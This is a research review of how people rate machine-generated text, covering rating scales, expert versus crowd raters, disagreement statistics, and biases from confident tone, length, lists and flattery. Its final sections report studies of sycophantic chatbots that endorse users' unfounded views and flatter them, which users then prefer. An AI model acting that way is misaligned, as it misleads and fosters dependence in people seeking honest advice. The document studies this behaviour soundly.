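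All these figures come from within single studies, so they don't show whether relative judgments are also more reproducible across teams.

### Sliders, reference sentences and picking the best and worst

In machine translation, a rating slider was useful mainly for catching careless raters. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had crowd workers judge the fluency of translations on a five-point scale or a slider. The slider did not improve agreement by itself. When the researchers grouped its scores into five bands, kappa between raters was 0.04 lower than on the five-point scale.

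The researchers had, however, hidden checks in each batch of 100 sentences. Ten sentences appeared twice, and ten others appeared both intact and in a damaged version with two words duplicated in the wrong places. A conscientious worker should lower the score for a damaged sentence by more than their scores vary between identical ones. Only 13% of the workers using the slider passed a statistical test of this. Among those who passed, kappa rose by up to 0.10 for self-consistency and, once the researchers had standardised each person's scores, by up to 0.14 for agreement between raters. The same filter didn't help on the five-point scale. The gain in agreement between raters is better evidence than the gain in self-consistency, which is partly built in because the test selects people who score repeated sentences alike.

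*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) describes how the yearly translation contest changed its rating method. Raters compared translations until 2016, when the organisers tried having them score translations from 0 to 100. The scores ranked the systems in much the same order as the comparisons and also gave an absolute measure of quality, so the organisers made scoring the standard in 2017.

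In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. They started from magnitude estimation, in which the rater sees a reference sentence with a fixed number, say 100, and gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good. In RankME, the rater scores all the systems' sentences together in this way. They compared RankME with ordinary magnitude estimation and a six-point scale, using 100 outputs from each of three systems that turned lists of facts into sentences. Three crowd workers judged each output for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality.

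| Intraclass correlation | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, all questions on one page | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality, separate tasks | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Naturalness, all questions on one page | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness, separate tasks | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

RankME gave the highest agreement when raters judged each criterion in a separate task. For overall quality, separating the criteria helped more than any change of scale, and with all the criteria on one page even RankME reached only 0.10. But for informativeness on the six-point scale, separating them lowered agreement from 0.93 to 0.78. Novikova and colleagues credit continuous scales with part of the improvement, but their six-point scale also lacked a reference sentence, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the scale from that of the reference.

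In best-worst scaling, the rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of giving each a number. An item's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. The method is efficient because, with four items, the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except the one between the middle two.

*Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that the usual agreement coefficients don't suit best-worst scaling, where disagreement can be useful. When raters split their votes between two nearly equal items, the items correctly get similar scores. Researchers instead measure split-half reliability by dividing the judgments at random into two halves, computing scores from each half and correlating them. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports a split-half reliability of 0.98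 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a rating scale, from more than 64,000 judgments by each method. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments. But the raters were judging how positive words and short phrases were. Holding four long chatbot answers in mind is much harder, so best-worst scaling may not need fewer judgments there.

### Is it legitimate to average the scores?

Researchers nearly always average ratings, yet the numbers on a five-point scale only put texts in order. If a rater thinks the step from 1 to 2 is much bigger than the step from 4 to 5, a 1 and a 5 are not worth the same to that rater as two 3s, though both pairs average 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that an average can mislead even when a rater sees all the steps as equal, because the rater has to round to a whole number.

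Suppose Ruth's exact opinion of an answer is a score between 0 and 5, which she rounds up to a whole number. Her exact scores are 3.0 and 3.0 for chatbot A's two answers, and 2.1 and 3.1 for chatbot B's, so A is better on average, by 3.0 to 2.6. After rounding, A has 3 and 3 while B has 3 and 4, so B is ahead by 3.5 to 3.0. Rounding added 0.9 to B's average and nothing to A's. The ranking reverses whenever rounding adds more to the worse system's average than to the better one's, by more than the true difference between them. Rounding can never change the difference by more than one point, so it can only reverse close comparisons, but many are close because new systems are often small improvements on old ones.

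The proof shows that such reversals can happen, not that they often do. They require one system's texts to fall mostly just above the rounding points and the other's mostly just below. When a study has many varied texts, rounding should affect both systems about equally. The close match between boxes and slider in the 2011 experiments also suggests that rounding did little harm there.

A slider reduces rounding, but raters may still use different parts of the scale, with one scoring only from 0 to 10 and another only from 90 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging scores across raters is safe only if the raters share the same endpoints. In translation, researchers can set these endpoints by showing raters a perfect and a terrible example, but they can't do this for short stories because there is no single perfect story.

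Their alternative is to ask about whole systems. They gave 90 crowd workers five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and five written by people. The workers rated each story from 1 to 5 and, for pairs of unnamed writers, estimated the percentage chance that one was better than the other. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to tie. The percentage estimates produced all five expected results, and the ratings produced two.

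This evidence against averaging is weaker than it looks. The average ratings rose with every increase in model size, by 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, but the last two increases were not statistically significant. Averaging was therefore less sensitive, but it did not reverse the order of the models. It also put the largest model 0.39 points above the human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this is probably an error, because an earlier study found that people could not tell the two apart. But people can prefer one writer's stories even if they cannot tell who wrote them.

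### What a comparison leaves out

A plain preference records which text won but not by how much. Suppose chatbot A beats B on nine questions through slightly better explanations, but on the tenth it tells a customer that a mortgage has no early-repayment charge when it has a large one. A has won 90% of the comparisons, but the bank should probably not use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue more generally that a system can win most comparisons and still be the less preferred one if it sometimes fails catastrophically. An average of direct ratings might also hide the mistake, but the score of 1 would remain in the data. A pointer that records strength of preference, like the one in the 2010 experiments, recovers part of the lost information.

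Comparisons don't measure absolute quality, so the share of wins also stays the same if both chatbots improve equally over a year. Researchers can add a fixed reference point by including a text of known quality in every comparison, as Belz and Kow did with the Wikipedia originals.

A simple vote between two outputs also hides the reason for the choice. Novikova and colleagues asked their workers to tick whether each sentence left out facts or added facts that were not in the source. One system ranked first on omissions and another on additions. A developer would fix those faults in different ways, but a vote between two sentences would not have revealed them. Public votes between chatbots have the same limitation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking about each criterion and then asking separately for an overall preference, so that raters decide for themselves how much each criterion matters.

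### One name, several qualities

Asking about separate criteria helps only if everyone knows what the criteria mean. In the picture experiments, "adequacy" meant how easily a reader could find the right picture. Novikova and colleagues treat "adequacy" as another word for informativeness, which in their study meant whether a sentence included all the useful facts from its source. Belz and Kow also used different names for criteria they explained in nearly the same way, "fluency" for pictures and "readability" for forecasts.

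*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020), the survey that found 15 meanings of "fluency", measured how common this is. It covered papers from two decades of the main language generation conferences, which contained 478 evaluations of single criteria under 204 names. The researchers grouped the evaluations by what the raters had apparently judged and found 71 distinct criteria. "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" eight. Conversely, some evaluations of "naturalness" and some of "usability" had both measured clarity.

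Of the 478 evaluations, 279 were reported without a definition of the criterion and 311 without the question put to raters. Fifty of the questions that the team could identify mixed several criteria, such as fluency and grammar. A rater who reads a grammatical but clumsy sentence then has to choose which criterion to rate, and raters may choose differently.

The counts of 15 and 71 are rough, because the team had trouble agreeing on them. In a trial of the second version of their scheme on ten papers, agreement on which criterion each evaluation had measured was an alpha of 0.12 across all nine labellers and 0.25 among the five who agreed best. The team improved the guidelines again before the final round but did not report agreement for it. Even so, this much disagreement among specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper is good evidence that ordinary readers can't tell what the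 raters judged.

Better definitions have been slow to spread. Four years later, Belz, Mille and colleagues observed in *QCET* that researchers still used widely differing names and that the 2020 list was unwieldy. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, reorganised the list and extended it to 111 criteria after checking it against 120 more papers. Each definition completes a sentence that begins "A better system", so the researcher has to state what improvement would look like. The taxonomy first separates criteria by whether the rater judges the text on its own or against the system's input, a target text, or something outside all of these.

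That distinction would matter to the bank. If a chatbot repeats an interest rate from an outdated leaflet it was given, its answer matches the leaflet but is wrong about the current rate. Nadia could give it a 5 and Piet a 1, and both would be applying "factual accuracy" sensibly.

Standard lists also expose criteria that are too broad to be useful. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that "adequacy" and "appropriateness" had the same definition as "overall quality", judged that definition too vague for raters, and recommended dropping all three. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the criteria from thousands of recent papers into an earlier version of the QCET taxonomy, and had to add six criteria to it. Two people checked 155 of the model's choices and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But approving a suggested label is easier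 than choosing one from more than a hundred, so these marks don't show that researchers working alone would classify their own criteria consistently.

In the RankME study, workers judged quality mostly by how a sentence sounded when they answered all the questions on one page, and mostly by what it contained when the questions were in separate tasks. The definition of overall quality, which named grammar, fluency and adequacy, was the same in both setups. On one page, workers' six-point scores for quality correlated at 0.54 with naturalness and 0.00 with informativeness. In separate tasks, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.54. Novikova and colleagues think the second pattern arose because workers saw the source facts when judging quality and informativeness, but not when judging naturalness. The results give some reason to doubt Belz and colleagues' expectation that two well-designed evaluations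 of the same criterion, with the same systems and data, will agree on which system is better, whatever the number of raters or the form of the question.

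## Do experts and ordinary raters reach the same verdict?

The bank could ask mortgage advisers to judge its chatbots' answers, or it could ask crowd workers, who are easier to find. Three studies from 2021 gave good reason to think that this choice matters. The studies tested GPT-3, its 2019 predecessor GPT-2, and translation programs from 2020. Those systems are long out of date, but the findings about raters are still useful.

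### Teachers and crowd workers on the same stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers. Both rated 200 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and stories that GPT-2 wrote from the same prompts, scoring each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Three crowd workers rated each story. Separate groups of workers rated the human stories on three different days, another group rated the GPT-2 stories, and a further group saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together and scored both. Three teachers rated the human stories and, a week later, the GPT-2 stories.

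In the table, the average for human stories comes before the slash and the average for GPT-2's after it.

| Criterion | Crowd workers, one kind of story | Crowd workers, side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 to 4.00 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
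| Likability | 3.37 to 3.73 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

When workers saw only one kind of story each, GPT-2's stories and the human-written ones got about the same scores. Workers who saw both kinds together rated the human stories clearly higher on everything but grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. The teachers found even larger differences without seeing the stories side by side.

Expertise may be only part of the reason. Each teacher had read 200 human stories before starting on GPT-2's, whereas the workers who rated only GPT-2's stories had no human stories to compare them with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to decide how to score, but most workers rated only one or two. Workers' ratings improved when they saw both kinds of story, which suggests that they lacked a point of comparison more than training in English. Three other teachers, hired online, gave similar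 results, but they followed the same procedure, so their results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the procedure.

### Who wrote this text?

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary raters could tell human from machine writing. Each of 780 crowd workers read five stories, news articles or recipes, and said whether a person or a program had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the program was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than chance. Nearly half of the reasons they gave for their verdicts on GPT-3 concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Different workers sometimes cited the same feature for opposite verdicts.

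The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three kinds of brief training. Accuracy was 52% after instructions on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts produced a significant gain overall, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. This is good evidence that a few minutes of training helps little, but the study did not test experts or longer courses.

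Some people are very good at telling machine-written articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, used 300 English articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half written by models from 2024. On the first 60, four people who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones. Five freelancers who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. These five then judged all 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to disguise their origin, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

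The researchers found the first of these five in a trial and recruited the other four for their similar experience, so they did not simply pick the highest scorers from a large group. But someone who recognises the habits of 2024's models may miss those of later ones. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the 30 that the researchers had disguised, because this rater took informal writing as a sign of a human author. Recognising machine text also doesn't make someone a good judge of whether it explains a subject such as mortgages correctly.

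### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave professional translators a more demanding task than choosing a number. They used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which raters mark individual errors and a formula turns the marks into a score. It works as follows:

1. The rater reads the original and the translation one segment at a time, usually a sentence, with the rest of the document in view.
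2. The rater highlights every error in the segment, or the five worst if there are more.
3. The rater gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style.
4. The rater gives each error a severity. A major error could mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.
5. The researchers add up the weights, which are 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for a neutral mark. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25.
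6. They average the totals over raters and then over segments. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a German leaflet tells customers that the bank charges no fee if they repay a loan early. A program translates this as "The bank charges a fee if you repay the credit early ." One translator marks three errors.

| Marked text | Correction | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a fee" | "no fee" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
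| "credit" | "loan" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the full stop | No space | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. If a second translator overlooks the space, and a third overlooks it and also accepts "credit", their totals are 6 and 5, and the segment's score is the average, 5.7. Another program produces "The bank takes no fee when you pay the loan back before time." This has two minor style errors, so it scores 2, which is better because lower scores mean fewer or less serious errors, although it reads less smoothly. A rater in a hurry who had to give a single overall score might have preferred the first translation.

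Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to separate systems. At that weight, five clumsy phrases count as much as one reversed meaning. That may be reasonable for news articles, but a bank would probably want a heavier penalty for an error that reverses the meaning of a statement about fees.

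The researchers applied the method to entries in the 2020 edition of the yearly translation contest. For each of two language pairs they chose ten sets of translations, including some by people. One group of professionals marked errors, a second group scored the same translations from 0 to 6, and crowd workers used the same 0-to-6 scale. The published rankings give these rank correlations with the ranking by error marks:

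| Ratings | English-German | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|
| The contest's own | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Other professionals, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The contest's ratings agreed poorly with the professionals'. For Chinese-English, the contest's raters ranked a human translation last of nine, while both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first. But this isn't a clean comparison of experts with ordinary people, because the contest's English-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and its Chinese-English raters were crowd workers who checked each translation against another English version instead of the Chinese original.

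A fairer comparison is between the crowd workers and the professionals who used the same scale. For English-German, the two groups ranked the systems almost identically, although the crowd workers' averages spanned only 0.46 points and the professionals' spanned 1.84. For Chinese-English, the crowd workers' eight highest averages were within 0.12 points of each other, and their ranking had little in common with the professionals'. Crowd workers can therefore rank translation systems well in some cases, but their scores are closer together, so small errors can more easily change the order.

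Crowd workers also seem to undervalue free translations. One English-German entry was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and the contest's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

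Ratings from professionals on the 0-to-6 scale cost about the same as ratings from crowd workers, while error marking cost three times as much. Error marking also made the professionals agree with each other more. Their average pairwise agreement for English-German was 0.58 with error marks and 0.30 with scores, and for Chinese-English it was 0.41 and 0.17.

### Supportive replies that agree too readily

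Recent chatbots can also have faults that are hard to see even in a reader's own language. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It wrote one reply as a friend, one as a therapist and one without a role. The researchers were interested in whether a reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the poster's own view. For example, a reply would count as endorsement if it told someone that their sister clearly meant to humiliate them when the only evidence was the poster's suspicion.

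Ninety-four American adults looked for behaviours such as endorsement and soothing in 90 replies, with about three people rating each reply. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 of the replies. In the 30 cases where both trained raters found endorsement, the majority of the ordinary raters also found it in 18, or 60%. For soothing, the figure was 86%. The ordinary raters gave the friend's and the therapist's replies almost the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. But when two language models coded nearly 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed more and offered fewer new perspectives than the therapist, a difference that helpfulness scores alone would not have shown.

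The trained raters had trouble with endorsement too. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, with an uncertainty interval of 0.04 to 0.64. Agreement between the ordinary raters' average endorsement scores and the trained raters' averages was 0.41. Averaging removes some noise, so the similar figures don't show that the two groups were equally reliable. But the 60% figure covers only the cases on which the trained raters agreed, so we can infer little from it about the cases on which they disagreed.

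### How often experts agree with each other

These studies suggest using experts, as Karpinska and colleagues recommend, but experts also disagree with one another, which makes the advice less helpful. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on medical conversations, and physicians judged whether the chatbots' answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that the physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's own analysis found lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, evidently because it calculated agreement differently.

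Physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the verdicts were that the answer met the criterion. Two physicians who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases. The observed agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, is a little under 0.4.

Harsh or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences in general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for severity, as the bank could with Ruth, would therefore achieve little here. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 82% of the variation to individual cases. That figure includes differences in answer quality that the physicians agreed on, because the statistical model had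 no term for the quality of each answer.

Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing facts might therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

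In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare pieces of work from their own occupation, such as documents, spreadsheets and slides, without telling them whether a person or an AI model had made each one. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, while chance agreement would be about 50% if ties were rare. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The graders considered style and layout as well as correctness, so two graders could notice the same faults and still prefer different documents.

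Experts can also disagree with themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine researchers and IT professionals who had scored business proposals on criteria such as innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Another 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but there may have been very few, since all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%. The result is therefore a poor estimate of experts' self-consistency, though it does give researchers a reason to measure it.

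Experts who disagree about single texts can still produce useful averages. The teachers who rated stories had an alpha of only 0.14 for the coherence of the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, yet their averages clearly separated the two. But experts can differ in severity as much as Ruth and her colleagues did. Among the translators who marked Chinese-English errors, the harshest averaged 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, although each marked similar amounts of output from every system. That gap is larger than the one between the eight machine systems, whose averages ranged from 5.03 to 5.85.

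### When the ordinary reader is the right judge

The bank needs advisers to judge whether an answer about early-repayment charges is correct, because most customers can't tell. But customers are better judges of whether the answer is clear to them, because an adviser who has used the term for twenty years may not notice that it needs explaining. An even better test of clarity would be to see whether customers can use the answer to work out what they would owe. Belz and Kow did something similar when they checked clarity ratings against people's success in finding the right picture. Clark and colleagues also recommend evaluations in which people consider how useful a text is.

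Expertise also helps little with matters of taste. The teachers' alpha for likability was −0.01 on the human stories and −0.07 on GPT-2's, so they shared no standard that ordinary readers might lack. A publisher that wants to know which stories the public will enjoy should ask a sample of the public.

A sample of ordinary raters has to resemble the people who will use the text. The raters in the emotional-support study read replies to strangers, and someone in distress might have reacted differently to a reply about their own life. Even raters who resemble the users can only report what they notice. Chi and colleagues therefore treat how helpful a reply seems and whether it endorses the writer's view as separate measures.

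The bank should keep customers' and advisers' scores separate for the same reason. If customers give an answer 5 for clarity and advisers give it 1 for accuracy, its average is 3, the same as for an answer that both groups rated 3. Only the separate scores show that the first answer is clear but wrong.

### Selecting crowd workers

Researchers who need many ratings often still use crowd workers and try to screen out the bad ones, but the usual filters are weak. Mechanical Turk lets researchers require a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers accepted. But employers rarely reject work, and Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more. Their own workers had to meet an approval threshold, have 1,000 accepted tasks and live in an English-speaking country. Even so, the average relevance score for the same human-written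 stories was 3.71 on two days and 3.46 on a third.

Many of these workers could not have read the stories properly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. The times recorded by the platform were too long, because workers can accept several tasks at once and do them one after another. For one worker, the platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story when the worker actually took 22. Researchers can get a better estimate from the time between a worker's submissions. On one of the three days, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score for human stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

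Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers before letting them evaluate summaries. One text contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers. Only 69% of the workers passed it. Just 26 also matched the researchers' answers closely enough to continue, and 12 of those, or 6% of the original group, completed a further set of 40 summaries that took about an hour. Finding each of these 12 workers cost about $43.

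Selection greatly improved agreement among workers. Eight of the twelve finished a later task, in which they compared the information in pairs of summaries, and their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. But on a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the two groups might agree fairly well or not at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests select for agreement and don't guarantee correct answers.

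Attention checks have a similar limit, because a person can read carefully and still lack the knowledge to judge. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants for copied, vague or otherwise unusable explanations, and the remaining workers still did no better than chance on GPT-3's texts. The bank would screen raters better by testing them on mortgage answers with planted errors.

Language models make all these checks less dependable. On the 50 questions about summaries, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.83 with the experts' judgments, far above the figure for any group of crowd workers. A worker who pasted the entrance test into a chatbot might therefore pass more easily than one who did it honestly. The chatbot could also follow the instruction in an attention check and write a plausible explanation. If several workers used the same model, their agreement would rise because they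 would share its mistakes. Researchers who used the ratings to test an automatic judge could then be comparing one language model with another. Very fast answers might reveal some of these workers, but workers can avoid this by waiting before they submit. The bank could have its raters work in a supervised room, but it would lose much of the convenience of hiring them online.

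## What sways raters apart from the quality of the text?

Suppose the bank's chatbot A sounds sure of everything, while chatbot B often adds that the customer should check with an adviser. The staff ask for ratings of accuracy, but a confident answer may seem more accurate than it is. If confidence adds 0.4 points to a rating, and 90% of A's answers sound confident compared with 20% of B's, A gains 0.36 points on average and B gains 0.08. The comparison shifts by 0.28 points in A's favour, whatever the facts. The general rule is:

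shift = size of the influence × (share of A's ratings affected − share of B's ratings affected)

The same rule gives the 0.6 points that A lost because Ruth, a harsh rater, rated more of its answers than the other chatbot's. If an influence affects the same share of both chatbots' ratings, the bracket is zero and the influence cancels out of the comparison, although both averages are still wrong. The bank can cancel out Ruth's severity by giving her the same number of answers from each chatbot. It can't cancel out the effect of A's confident tone this way, because the tone is part of A's answers.

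### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what a single quality score reflects. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevant material or false statements.

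The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, so the study is weak evidence about them.

The low weight for factual errors reflects how often raters notice them as well as how much they mind them, so it doesn't prove that people care little about facts. False statements are harder to notice than refusals. The raters who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1), and noise in the marks makes the estimated weight smaller. Either way, a text with false statements can still score well, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the scores.

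Hosking and colleagues also included pairs in which both texts came from the same model but one answered a different request. Raters scored the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and as contradicting itself. Neither fault depends on the request, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

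The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters formed a bad first impression and let it influence their answers to the other questions. Another possibility is that some raters took "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". Under either explanation, the marks for factual errors partly measured relevance.

In the summary ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, scores for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of 1. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence of one. Good summaries may be good in several ways at once, and the raters' instructions defined overall quality partly in terms of the other three criteria.

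In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by giving five models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in the 1,500 answers collected, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

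| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was widest for authoritative answers. Crowd workers found errors at less than a third of the rate in authoritative answers that they did in cautious ones, while the researchers found them at about twice the rate. The researchers think the cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors crowd workers reported, but it made them miss more repetition. They found repetition in 3.2% of the complex answers, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

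The researchers' own checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing and could infer an answer's hidden instruction from its tone. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly 6 and 14 answers with errors, and the true rates could be closer together. However, if the researchers had only been stricter than the crowd workers, the error rates for both groups of answers should have moved in the same direction. The crowd workers' lower rate for authoritative answers is hard to explain unless those answers contained fewer errors, and the researchers found no sign of that.

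The evidence on overall quality is weaker. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Assertive answers may seem better, but it is also quite likely that good answers seemed more assertive, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer tends to persuade. The hidden instructions should help to show whether assertiveness affects quality scores, since the researchers controlled them, and cautious answers did get the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower the scores whatever the tone of the other answers.

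The models in this study date from 2023, so its error rates don't apply to current ones. The effect of confidence on readers seems more likely to persist. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered questions, saw a language model's answers and could then revise their own. Among those who also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Among those who saw only the model's answers, accuracy rose by about as much, but confidence rose only from 67% to 78%. The participants were answering questions, not rating texts, but seeing the model's stated confidence made them surer without making them noticeably more accurate. The same effect in a rater would lead them to overlook errors.

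### Length, lists and flattery

Raters often prefer longer answers. In Hosking and colleagues' first study, quality scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, reports a preference of 12.9% for longer replies among human judges and 17.3% among automatic ones. But some of this preference may be for the extra content that longer answers usually contain.

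Researchers can separate a feature's effect from that of whatever usually accompanies it by comparing two versions of the same answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with being chosen, so raters on the whole slightly disliked these changes. This suggests that the usual preference for long answers comes largely from their content, although the padding in the rewritten answers may have been unusually obvious. Raters also had to give written reasons for each choice, which probably made them more careful than usual.

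Lists were the exception. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, chose the version with a list in most pairs, and raters chose it about as often. In existing preference data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Whether this preference is a bias depends on the criterion. A list may make the steps of a mortgage application clearer and so deserve a higher score for clarity, but it would not deserve a higher score for accuracy, because the facts are the same.

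Flattery has given less consistent results. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters chose the flattering version only about half the time, but the flattery was crude and praised someone else's opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy. People seem to respond differently when a chatbot agrees with them personally. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. Participants rated a flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-flattering chatbot's, and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering one again. The size of the effect on quality is uncertain, with a plausible range in the hypothetical chats from about half the estimate to one and a half times it.

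In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference is a legitimate answer to the question they were asked, but it would become a bias if the researchers treated it as a judgement of the quality of the advice.

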